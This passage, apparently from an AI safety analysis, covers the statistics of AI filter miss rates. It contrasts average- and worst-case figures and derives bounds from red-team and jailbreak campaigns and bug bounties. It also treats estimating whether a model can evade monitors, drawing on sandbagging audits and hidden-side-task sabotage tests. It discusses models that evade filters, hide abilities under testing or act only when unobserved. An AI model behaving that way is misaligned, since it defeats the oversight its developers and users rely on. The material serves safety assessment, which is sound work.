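The monitor stayed the same, but the kind of crash it had to prevent changed. C5 had learned to avoid many of the situations in which the monitor would have saved the car, and a larger share of the remaining situations were too hard for the monitor. This involved no intent, and C5's training did not use the monitor's alerts.

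The car that Terrosi and colleagues tested drove badly. Even C5, on its own in light traffic, crashed about once every three and a half kilometres. The monitor made every version of the car safer, but the set-up left out crashes that the monitor might cause by braking for no reason. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that such "nasty surprises" can happen, without estimating how often, but this is enough to defeat a safety argument that assumes they can't.

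The same thing could happen with an AI model and the filter with one weak type. Suppose the old model produces 1,000 harmful outputs in a year, 100 of each type, and the filter misses 40. A new model produces 90% fewer outputs of each of the nine types the filter catches well, and the same number of the weak type. Harmful outputs fall from 1,000 to 190, but the filter still misses about 32 of them, so its miss rate rises from 4% to 17%. If the new model also produces 50% more outputs of the weak type, the filter misses about 47, which is more than it missed with the old model, even though the new model produces 76% fewer harmful outputs.

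This seems especially likely if the developer trains the new model on outputs that the filter flagged, since that training targets exactly what the filter already catches.

So a miss rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. Switching models can change q, and it can also change m0 even if neither model ever tries to evade the filter. Popov and Strigini say that a checker's detection rate cannot be defined without assuming a particular system, or a population of systems, for it to check. In principle, a new system could move the rate anywhere between 0 and 100%. They think the extremes are unlikely, but an old measurement is of little use without some argument about how wrong it might now be.

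Such an argument exists for some hardware tests, in which engineers check a computer's error detection by exposing the computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in use. If the types of radiation and the places it strikes are the same, faults become more frequent but their mix shouldn't change, so Popov and Strigini expect the measured detection rate to hold in normal use. They are much more doubtful about tests in which researchers plant artificial bugs in software, because the checker's success against planted bugs may be unrelated to its success against real ones. Harmful outputs that testers write for an AI filter seem more like the planted bugs. To reuse an old m0, the company would need evidence that its new model's harmful outputs have roughly the same mix of types as the old model's, and measuring again is usually simpler.

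### The case for worst-case figures

Training changes the mix of harmful outputs unintentionally, but a model that deliberately evades the filter has an incentive to produce only the type that, as far as it can tell, the filter misses most often. The average miss rate over the ten types therefore doesn't measure the risk from such a model.

The blog post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that a defender should ask whether any findable weak spot exists when something is optimising against them, and how common weak spots are when the process is indifferent. Closing four of a filter's five equally common gaps would therefore prevent most accidental misses, but it might make no difference to a model that knows about the fifth. The post also rejects the argument that a plan is probably fine because only a small fraction of possible actions would be disastrous, since a capable adversary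 will look for those actions.

Rios and Rios Insua describe a similar dispute among terrorism researchers. Ezell and colleagues defended the use of standard risk assessment for terrorist attacks, while Cox and Brown objected to modelling terrorists like random accidents. The disputed formula multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the size of the consequences, just like the simple estimate for the sabotage example. Ezell and colleagues saw no fundamental difference between applying it to earthquakes and to terrorists, because in both cases the probabilities represent what the assessor currently knows.

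Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an attacker can do research before choosing, and will act on what the *attacker* knows. In their example of two possible attacks, everyone agrees that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, cutting the deaths at either to 200,000.

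Suppose an attacker can find out in advance whether attack B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker chooses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to attack A, which has a 30% chance of working. The overall chance of a successful attack is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%, higher than for either option alone. Under a standard analysis, the defender would expect attack B and protect heavily against it, which saves 540,000 lives on average. Protecting lightly against both attacks saves 576,000, so the standard analysis leads to the wrong defence even though the defender's probabilities for A and B were accurate.

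An attacker can also gain by waiting. Brown and Cox imagine one who attacks only on days when the chance of success is above some level. The success rate of the attacks that take place then depends on the attacker's patience, which the formula omits. A misaligned AI model that acts only when it expects to go unnoticed would be patient in this sense.

Better information can also reduce attacks. If the attacker in the example can research both options, there is a 28% chance that they learn neither would work and don't attack. In the AI case, the same knowledge that raises m1 can lower a1, the chance that a model able to evade the filter makes an attempt.

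### The case against them

Nobody knows the maximum miss rate. The company could assume it is 100%, but then the worst-case miss rate is an assumption that required no testing of the filter.

That assumption may also be literally true of every filter. Popov and Strigini observe that a checker either catches the failure caused by a given fault on a given input or doesn't, and that detection rates between 0 and 100% come from averaging over many such cases. (An AI filter with some randomness could fall in between.) The 31% for the weak type is such an average. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same output, it always misses the same 31 in every 100 outputs of that type, and the miss rate would be 100% for a model that could tell which outputs those were. The maximum therefore depends on how finely the assessor divides the outputs into types. If each output is its own type, the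 maximum is 100% for any imperfect filter whose verdicts are consistent in this way.

A figure that is the same for every filter can't help anyone choose between them. Computer scientists face this problem with worst-case analysis, which judges an algorithm by its performance on the hardest possible input. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives the example of a computer with a small fast memory, which needs a rule for what to discard when that memory is full. In practice, discarding whatever has gone unused the longest works better than discarding whatever arrived first. But any rule that involves no randomness will fail on every request in some sequence. Both rules therefore have a worst-case failure rate of 100%, even though one works better in practice.

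Worst-case tests also don't measure how often a classifier fails. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) estimates the probability that a classifier's answer stays the same when random noise is added to its input. The usual adversarial test determines only whether that probability is less than one, so a classifier that fails for one change in a billion gets the same result as one that fails for half of them.

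Roughgarden also objects that worst-case analysis in effect assumes an input chosen to defeat the algorithm, which he calls "rather paranoid", but he makes an exception for security. A filter facing a model that may be trying to evade it is surely a security application, so the objection has little force here. The problem of ranking remains, because a company that expects deliberate evasion still has to choose a filter, and a finding that all of them fail in the worst case doesn't help it choose.

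A low worst-case miss rate may also be impossible to achieve in practice. One researcher, commenting on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, expects that most worst-case assumptions make the problem unsolvable, and that even a fairly restricted adversary will defeat language models that must stay accurate on ordinary tests. If so, requiring a low worst-case miss rate would rule out every filter, including ones that prevent a great deal of harm.

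### Using both figures

Several researchers have looked for a measure between the average and the worst case. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, train classifiers to withstand most changes to their inputs instead of all of them. A commenter on the blog post suggests percentiles, which engineers already use to describe how slow a website is for the users who wait longest. Both ideas work well when misses happen by chance, but they may leave out the cases that matter against a deliberate evader. In the example with ten types, the filter's miss rate at the 80th percentile is 1%, because the weak type lies above the cut-off.

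Rice and colleagues instead raise each loss to some power, average the results and take the corresponding root. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average. As the power grows, the largest losses dominate and the result approaches the maximum. For the miss rates of the ten types, the result is 4% with a power of 1, about 10% with a power of 2 and about 25% with a power of 10. The weak type affects the result at every power, but it is hard to see what evidence the company could use to choose the power. In the formula with s, the probability that the model can find the weak type plays a similar role, and the company can at least investigate that probability by testing the model.

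Roughgarden describes another approach, in which researchers sort inputs by some measurable property and prove a worst-case guarantee for each level of it, rather than one guarantee for all inputs. For memory rules, the property is how much a sequence of requests returns to the same data, which lets researchers explain why the better rule performs better. For a filter, the equivalent would be the maximum over the outputs that a model with stated abilities and information could find. This is a more useful target for m1 than the maximum over all outputs, because a model that can evade the filter may still be far from finding its worst gap.

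The mixture formula combines the average-case and worst-case miss rates, as it did in turning the company's 2% and 90% into a single figure of 6.4%. It can also rank filters that have the same worst-case rate. Suppose the company compares two filters and, to be safe, sets m1 to 100% for both. The first has an m0 of 2%, and the assessors think there is a 5% chance that the model can evade it. The second has an m0 of 4%, but they think the chance of evasion is only 2%. The miss probabilities are 6.9% and 5.9%, so the second filter is better. The average-case rates alone would have favored the first filter, and the worst-case rates alone would have shown no difference.

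All of this depends on having a value for q, and advocates of worst-case figures can fairly object that an assessor who can't find the weak spot will struggle to estimate how likely the model is to find it. Brown and Cox doubt that a defender can always settle on one correct probability for what an attacker will do. They recommend considering every probability consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the option whose highest expected loss across those probabilities is smallest. If the company can say only that q lies between 1% and 20%, its miss probability lies between 2.9% and 19.6%, which is still a wide range but much narrower than 2% to 90%.

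## What red-team trials bound, and how tightly

Suppose the hypothetical company's 2% miss rate comes from testing 500 harmful actions, of which the filter missed 10. The true rate could be higher because the number of tests is limited. A standard formula gives an upper limit on the true rate, but that limit covers less than a reader of a safety case might assume.

### The exact binomial bound

The formula is the Clopper–Pearson bound, or exact binomial bound. Imagine raising the true miss rate, p, from 2% upwards. The higher it goes, the less likely it is that 500 tests would produce only 10 misses or fewer. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

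P(10 or fewer misses in 500 trials, if the true rate is p) = 0.05

Solving this numerically gives about 3.4%. Raising m0 from 2% to 3.4% increases the company's overall miss probability from 6.4% to 7.7%.

If the filter misses nothing at all, the equation is simple enough to solve by hand.

1. If the true miss rate is p, the filter catches any one harmful output with probability 1 − p.
2. It catches all the outputs in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
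3. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
4. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is roughly 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation in step 4 the rule of three. For 520 tests without a miss, the exact bound is 0.57% and the rule of three gives 0.58%.

The rule of three is a poor approximation when n is small. Suppose five independent red-team campaigns all fail to get past a filter. The exact upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 45%, while the rule of three gives 60%. Even the exact bound is high because five campaigns that each had a 45% chance of success would still all fail about one time in twenty. The company would need 59 campaigns without a success to get the bound below 5%, so a handful of failed campaigns isn't enough on its own to support its illustrative q of 5%.

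"95% confidence" usually means that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, the software would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. To claim that, an assessor also needs a view of which rates were plausible before the tests. The bounds calculated here are one-sided. Some papers report two-sided 95% intervals, which allow 2.5% at each end and so have a higher upper limit (0.71% for 520 tests without a miss).

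### An upper bound for the procedure, a lower bound for the worst case

All of these figures are upper bounds on the miss rate of a *testing procedure*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends both on the model and on how the testers try to draw out harmful outputs, how they score the results, which threat they consider and how they choose their samples.

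Tests by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, show how much the choice of attacks can matter. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked the safeguards of leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, and with 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer chose from the same techniques. They counted a combination as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations qualified, which gives an upper bound of 2.7%, while 231 of the expert's 500 qualified, or 46%. The 2.7% bound is valid for random combinations, but it would understate the expert's success rate by a factor of 17.

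A red-team result gives only a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate, as with the METR tester's attack on Anthropic's monitor. The same monitor missed one of 15 model-generated attacks, which gives an upper bound of 28% on its miss rate for attacks generated that way, even though its maximum miss rate is close to 100%.

To apply a red team's upper bound to the deployed model, the company must assume that the red team was at least as able to evade the filter as the model will be. If that is true, the model should get through no more often than the red team did, so the bound holds for the model. Ability here includes skill, knowledge of the filter and time to work on it. The assumption must also hold for the model in use, which may have information that the testers lacked.

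Repeated campaigns raise the risk, just as repeated single attempts do. If each campaign has a 5% chance of success, ten independent campaigns have about a 40% chance of at least one success.

Running more trials doesn't show that the red team is capable enough. Ten thousand failed attacks by a weak red team give a very precise estimate of that team's success rate, but not of a stronger team's. Evidence of the testers' ability has to come from elsewhere, such as positive controls, which are reference models known to have the ability being tested for.

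### What counts as one trial

In the formula, n is the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of prompts. Kaur counts each prompt as a trial when testers run a fixed list, but counts the whole campaign as one trial when they adapt as they go. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one in light of the last, has therefore run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting adaptive probes as separate trials.

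Suppose each of the five failed campaigns consisted of 100 probes. Treating the probes as 500 independent trials gives an upper bound of 0.6%, compared with 45% when each campaign counts as one trial. Even if the 0.6% were valid, it would only bound the chance that a single probe gets through. A model trying to evade the filter may keep adapting until something works and then reuse it, so the chance that a whole campaign succeeds is more relevant to q.

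Fixed lists have a milder form of the same problem. People often write many test prompts from a few templates, and a filter that catches one prompt from a template will tend to catch the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ measures how strongly results within a template are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

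An invented test has 500 prompts, with 25 from each of 20 templates, and a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the 500 prompts carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. If the filter misses none of them, the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the miss rate vary between templates. With the same inputs, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%. If prompts from the same template always had the same result, the test would amount to 20 trials and the bound would be 14%.

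Failures can also cluster in time, when a system receives a run of similar inputs that it handles badly. Salako and Zhao analyse this with a model in which each failure changes the chance that the next test fails too. Suppose a filter's true miss rate is 1% and the company runs 520 tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is 0.5%. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, but the long-run miss rate is still 1%, misses come in runs of about ten and the chance of seeing none rises to 59%. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence that the miss rate is below 1% when misses cluster.

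When testers sample several responses to each prompt, the failure rate per prompt can differ from the rate per response. Kaur gives the example of the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported problems on four of 328 prompts. That gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card counted only prompts. We can't use those numbers to calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

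### How many trials a rare miss takes

Used in reverse, the zero-failure formula gives the probability that a flawed filter passes a test, which Kaur calls "false certification". Kaur's calculations are for harmful outputs from a model, but the same arithmetic applies to a filter's misses. The table gives the probability of seeing no failures for several true failure rates and numbers of independent trials, and the number of trials needed to keep that probability below 5%.

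| True rate | 250 trials | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Every tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many trials. The largest of the eight public test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for a rate of 1% and too few for 0.1%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on what is feasible, and a rate of 0.001% is beyond it. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. (A stricter standard, based on how far a clean result should shift the assessor's odds, needs more trials again: 460,514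 for a tenfold shift at 0.001%.)

Kaur argues against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. At a rate of 1%, a few hundred independent prompts are enough to make a clean result informative. Comparing two systems takes more prompts than setting a limit on one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each system. A company may therefore need a much larger test to show that a new filter has half the miss rate of the old one than it needed to bound the old filter's miss rate.

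Kaur lists several limitations. The mathematics is elementary, and its core comes from a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers have published few estimates for leading models. The eight collections measure different things, and one of them tests whether models refuse harmless requests. The sample sizes depend on trials being roughly independent. Kaur considers the most important open question about the results to be whether adaptive testing can find rare harms with far fewer trials, which would change the limit on what testing can establish.

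Using more prompts also doesn't make them representative. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were much more like one another than like the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### Bounds from recent red-team results

Calculating a bound requires both the number of successes and the number of trials. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact figures for both. Several publications from 2026 have usable counts, though some are rounded.

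Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two bug bounties that rewarded outside red-teamers for getting past filters that block help with cyberattacks. The public bounty received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took roughly 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks, but two attempts each succeeded on a single task. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

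*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found in each of its four filter systems. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version.

The upper bounds in this table treat every attempt as an independent trial:

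| Test | Successes | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, random attacks | 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| Timm and colleagues, Claude Fable 5, expert's attacks | 0 | 500 | 0.60% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0030% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0028% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0018% |
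| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0024% |
| Anthropic, public bounty, universal jailbreaks | 0 | about 100,000 | 0.0030% |
| Anthropic, public bounty, any success | 2 | about 100,000 | 0.0063% |
| Anthropic, private bounty | 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% |

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol either, so its bounds are the same as those for Claude Fable 5.

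The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but even on this generous reading, its upper bound is higher than the two-stage system's because red-teamers made far fewer attempts on it. One success against the production system and five against the two-stage system are too few to show which is harder to beat.

The bounds for the bounties and for *Constitutional Classifiers++* are also far too low if the proper unit is the campaign. Suppose a campaign takes 40 hours. The 1,736 hours on the production system then amount to about 43 campaigns with one success, which gives an upper bound of 11% per campaign. Anthropic's public bounty amounts to 25 campaigns with no universal jailbreak, which gives the same bound. These bounds are thousands of times higher than the bounds per attempt. The 40 hours is arbitrary, but any plausible length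 gives a bound measured in percent rather than thousandths of a percent.

The random attacks that Timm and colleagues used don't adapt to the model, so treating each as a trial is more reasonable, although many share techniques. But they are drawn from more than 100 million possible combinations. An upper bound of 0.3% on the share that work would still allow about 300,000 working jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three to estimate, with 95% confidence, that finding a universal jailbreak for one of the two strongest models, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. The figure assumes the attacker searches with FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, warns that the finding is "not a certificate of safety".

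None of the 569,000 bounty queries to the two-stage system led to a jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would, so the upper bound on the rate of such jailbreaks is about 1 in 190,000 queries. That bound applies to the bounty's participants, who were less able than the expert red-teamers who found universal jailbreaks for the same system outside the bounty, with substantial effort and automated tools.

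The system card also describes tests by five outside teams on Claude Fable 5's cyber filters or a close copy of them. None reported a jailbreak that reliably unlocked long tasks in general. If each team counts as one campaign, there were no successes in five, and the upper bound is again 45%. One team completed one of the harder tasks Anthropic had set, so if completing any set task counts as a success, the bound is 66%. Another team, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), got answers to individual harmful questions within a few hours. If those answers also count as a success, there were two in five, and the bound is 81%. All three figures are rough, because the teams worked for different lengths of time and on different tasks.

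The system card also reports a hacking benchmark that Anthropic ran on Claude Fable 5, in which the model's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. The model was working on the tasks and not trying to evade the filters, so the result is evidence about m0, the miss rate without evasion. Three misses in 410 give an upper bound of 1.9% on that rate. The true bound is probably somewhat higher, since the runs appear to be ten on each of 41 tasks and so not fully independent. The flags came after 27 turns on average, so even in flagged runs the filters did not stop everything.

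### What limited effort leaves out

The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the testers had little time or few resources, the uncertainty about what the model could do is wider than the bound, and we can't calculate how much wider from the formula.

A large number of attacks can come from very few people. A single red-teamer chose all 500 expert combinations in the FAR.AI tests, so they are a fair sample of what that person would try but include only one expert.

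Red-teamers often make more progress the longer they work, so a bound from 20-hour campaigns doesn't apply to 200-hour campaigns. AISI's team needed a few hours to get answers to individual questions. After about two more days, its jailbreaks sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, and the team was still improving them when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic itself describes the filters' strength by duration rather than by a fixed miss rate, and expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

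Restricted access can make a filter look stronger than it is. Participants in Anthropic's bounties had no programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. Those in the public bounty also faced a similar but not identical set of filters. Anthropic's own automated red-teaming agent had more freedom to retry, and it got Claude Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. That is the share of tasks completed, with many tries at each, so it isn't directly comparable with two successes in 100,000 attempts, but it is much less reassuring about the same kind of filter.

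Some testers get far more access. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and let the team see its monitor models' reasoning. It also switched off some protections so that the team could test others separately. If testers can't get through under those conditions, that is better evidence that a model with inside knowledge would fail too.

Fine-tuning (further training for a specific purpose) affects how strong an AI attacker is. A model that is only instructed to attack a filter may refuse or make a weak attempt because of its safety training. Anthropic's automated agent avoided this problem by using a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual tendency to refuse. Testers can go further and train a model to beat the particular filter. If they don't, their result may be weak evidence about a model that has learned to evade filters in some other way.

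The scoring can also miss successes. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated grader against human labels, it had missed 23.6% of the responses that people judged to be real jailbreaks. If a grader catches only 76.4% of successes, recording none in n independent trials gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 3.9/n instead of 3/n. The effect on universal jailbreaks could be larger. The grader missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology, so an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Timm and colleagues don't think these errors change how the models compare. But their hand-labelled responses from earlier Claude and GPT models contained no real jailbreaks, so the check couldn't show how often the grader misses successes against strongly defended models.

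A large figure for effort can't replace these counts. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks while preparing its GPT-5.6 models, but that doesn't determine n, the number of independent trials. Likewise, Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for its later model Claude Fable 5.1. A statement like that could correspond to a bound of 45% or a fraction of a percent, depending on n.

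An assessor can get a rough sense of how much the red team's ability matters by putting a probability on the extra premise. Suppose the company runs 59 campaigns without a success, for an upper bound of 5%, and its assessors are 80% sure that the red team was at least as able as the model will be. If it wasn't, the campaigns set no upper limit, so a cautious assessor would use 100%. Taking the 5% at face value, the weighted figure is

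0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 100% = 24%

Another 59 clean campaigns by the same red team would lower this bound only to 22%. Running just 59 clean campaigns, but with testers good enough to make the assessors 95% sure of the premise, would lower it to about 10%.

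## Estimating the probability that the model can evade

So far the invented company has set q at 5% without explaining the figure. Outside red teams provide only indirect evidence about q, because their results depend on how their skill compares with the model's. A more direct test is to tell the model itself to get harmful outputs past the filter. If it succeeds repeatedly, the assessors can be nearly certain that it can evade the filter. If it fails, they should lower q by an amount that depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability in a model that had it.

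### Updating q after a failed attempt

The assessors need a starting probability, or prior, which might come from results for the previous model and from the new model's general skill. Say the company's prior is 30%. Its test reveals evasion capability 80% of the time when a model has it, and never when a model lacks it. (These figures are illustrative, like everything else about the company.) The model takes the test and gets nothing past the filter. That could happen in two ways:

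- The model has the ability and the test didn't reveal it: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06
- The model lacks the ability: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70

By Bayes' rule, the new q is the first number's share of the total, 0.06 / 0.76, or 7.9%. In general, if d is the test's detection rate,

new q = q × (1 − d) / [q × (1 − d) + (1 − q)]

Now suppose the possibility that the model is sandbagging cuts d to 40%. The same failed attempt then lowers q only to 0.18 / 0.88, or 20.5%. With the company's other numbers, the miss probability is 20.0%, compared with 8.9% if d is 80% and 28.4% before the test. We can't tell from the test result which value of d is right.

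The prior matters too. This table gives q after one failed attempt:

| Prior | d = 95% | d = 80% | d = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 7.9% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 16.7% | 37.5% |

To get from a prior of 30% to the 5% it has been using, the company would need a test with a detection rate of about 88%.

Repeating a weak test may lower q only slightly, because a sandbagging model's results are probably not independent from one run to the next. If each run had an independent 40% chance of revealing the ability, a second failure to reveal it would lower q to 13.4%, and more failures would bring it close to zero. But the 40% may instead arise because the test catches 80% of able models that do their best, and the assessors think half of all able models would sandbag so well that it never catches them. A second failure then lowers q only to 18.2%, and no number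 of further failures can take it below 17.6%. Kaur makes the same point in terms of information, arguing that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is under test, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal.

A clean test also makes it more likely that a model able to evade the filter is sandbagging. In this version of the example, sandbagging models account for 83% of the q that remains after the first failure. A model that hides an ability from its developer is presumably more likely than average to use it, so when the assessors lower q, they may also have to raise a1, the chance that an able model makes an attempt.

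### Telling able models from unable ones

The company's test never gives a false positive, which is unrealistic. Real tests often use a monitor that differs from the deployed filter, and if that monitor is weaker, a model may evade it without being able to evade the filter. Let f be the chance that the test shows evasion in a model that could not evade the filter. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the model can evade the filter by (1 − d) / (1 − f), and n independent clean results multiply the odds by that ratio to the power n.

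So a clean result is informative only to the extent that d and f differ. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates for several kinds of red-team test, where the two hypotheses are that a model's risk is elevated or acceptable. Applied to the company's prior of 30%, with "able" and "unable" as the hypotheses, they give:

| Test | d | f | Clean results | New q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 24.8% |
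| Discriminating campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 4.5% |
| Undiscriminating campaign | 90% | 85% | 1 | 22.2% |
| Undiscriminating campaign | 90% | 85% | 5 | 5.3% |
| Campaign that can't discriminate | 90% | 90% | any number | 30% |

One clean discriminating campaign lowers q more than five clean undiscriminating ones, although d is 90% for both kinds. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match the single discriminating campaign. Kaur concludes that attack success rate, which red teams usually report, is the wrong measure of a test's quality because it reflects only d.

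The same ratio of rates determines how much a success should raise q. If the model passes the discriminating test, q rises from 30% to 79%. If it passes the test with an f of 85%, q rises only to 31%, because nearly every model passes that test.

### Positive controls

The company can estimate d by running the same test on a positive control, a model that it knows can evade the filter, and counting how often the test reveals the ability. Kaur argues that without this measurement, nobody can say how much evidence a clean result provides. Kaur adds that laboratories routinely build such models but hardly ever publish the detection rates.

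A few runs on a control give only a rough estimate of d. If the test reveals the ability in eight of ten independent runs, the estimate is 80%, but the exact binomial method gives a 95% lower limit of 49%. With d at 49%, a clean result on the new model lowers q from 30% to about 18%, rather than to the 7.9% obtained with d at 80%.

The choice of control is a bigger problem. The easiest way to make one is to train a model to evade the filter on request. Such a model has no reason to hold back, so the test will often reveal its ability. If the model being assessed holds back when it infers that it is being tested, the d measured on the control is too high for that model, and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the sandbagging problem. In the company's case, accounting for it raises the estimated probability that the model can evade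 from 7.9% to 20.5%.

Measuring f is even harder because it requires a model known to be unable to evade, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for f when f can't be estimated. This is the cautious choice for a clean result, since a higher f makes the result less informative.

A better control would be a model that has the ability but hides it. Researchers have built models that hide their ability on ordinary benchmarks, though not their ability to evade a filter, and the results suggest that d can be quite low.

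### The sandbagging audit

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team of researchers hide underperformance in AI models and another group try to find it. The red team produced five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The password let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability they were hiding. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with the password than without it.

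The red team could also give any of the models strange but harmless habits, such as switching languages. These habits made the benign models look suspicious, so the auditors could not do well just by flagging everything odd.

The auditors, three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three benign models. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours, they could also train the models. Training exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, reading transcripts and changing prompts had mostly worked, though one sandbagger went undetected.

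The methods differed a good deal in how much they helped:

- Reading transcripts and changing the prompt were unreliable, and they produced many of the false alarms.
- Probes did better. They pointed to deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, but the harmless habits set them off as well, and the auditors found the results hard to interpret.
- Training a model on a single correct answer from the test in question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Training on other tests, or training the model not to refuse, didn't work.

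Training on correct answers still led to false alarms because it sometimes improved the benign models too. False alarms matter less for estimating q, since the company only needs to know what its model can do when it isn't sandbagging, not whether it was sandbagging before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it.

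Ten models across both games and one team of auditors were too few to estimate detection rates, so "one in two" is too uncertain to use in Bayes' rule. The models also differ from the ones that worry people most. Their creators trained them directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about it, and such reasoning might have made the sandbagging easier to detect. On the other hand, a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal might resist the training that worked so well here.

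Anthropic has had more success with audits of deliberately misaligned models. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes an exercise in which a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and did not flag either of the two benign ones. But Anthropic had not trained those three models to conceal what they were doing. In another exercise, the automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted quirks. One of the three it missed was a passive form of sandbagging that was easy to confuse with lack of skill.

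### Tests with a hidden side task

The main published evidence about evasion capability comes from tests in which a developer gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tells it to complete both without looking suspicious to a monitor. In SHADE-Arena, the test that Anthropic has used most, the monitor is another language model that reviews the whole run and scores how suspicious it looks. The result is the share of runs in which the model completes the side task and the monitor's score stays below a threshold.

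| Claude model | Reported (2026) | Monitor sees the reasoning | Monitor doesn't see it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | 18% | 16% (no reasoning) | Some work on prompts |
| Mythos Preview | April, June | About 3.8% | 15.5% | First figure is for long reasoning |
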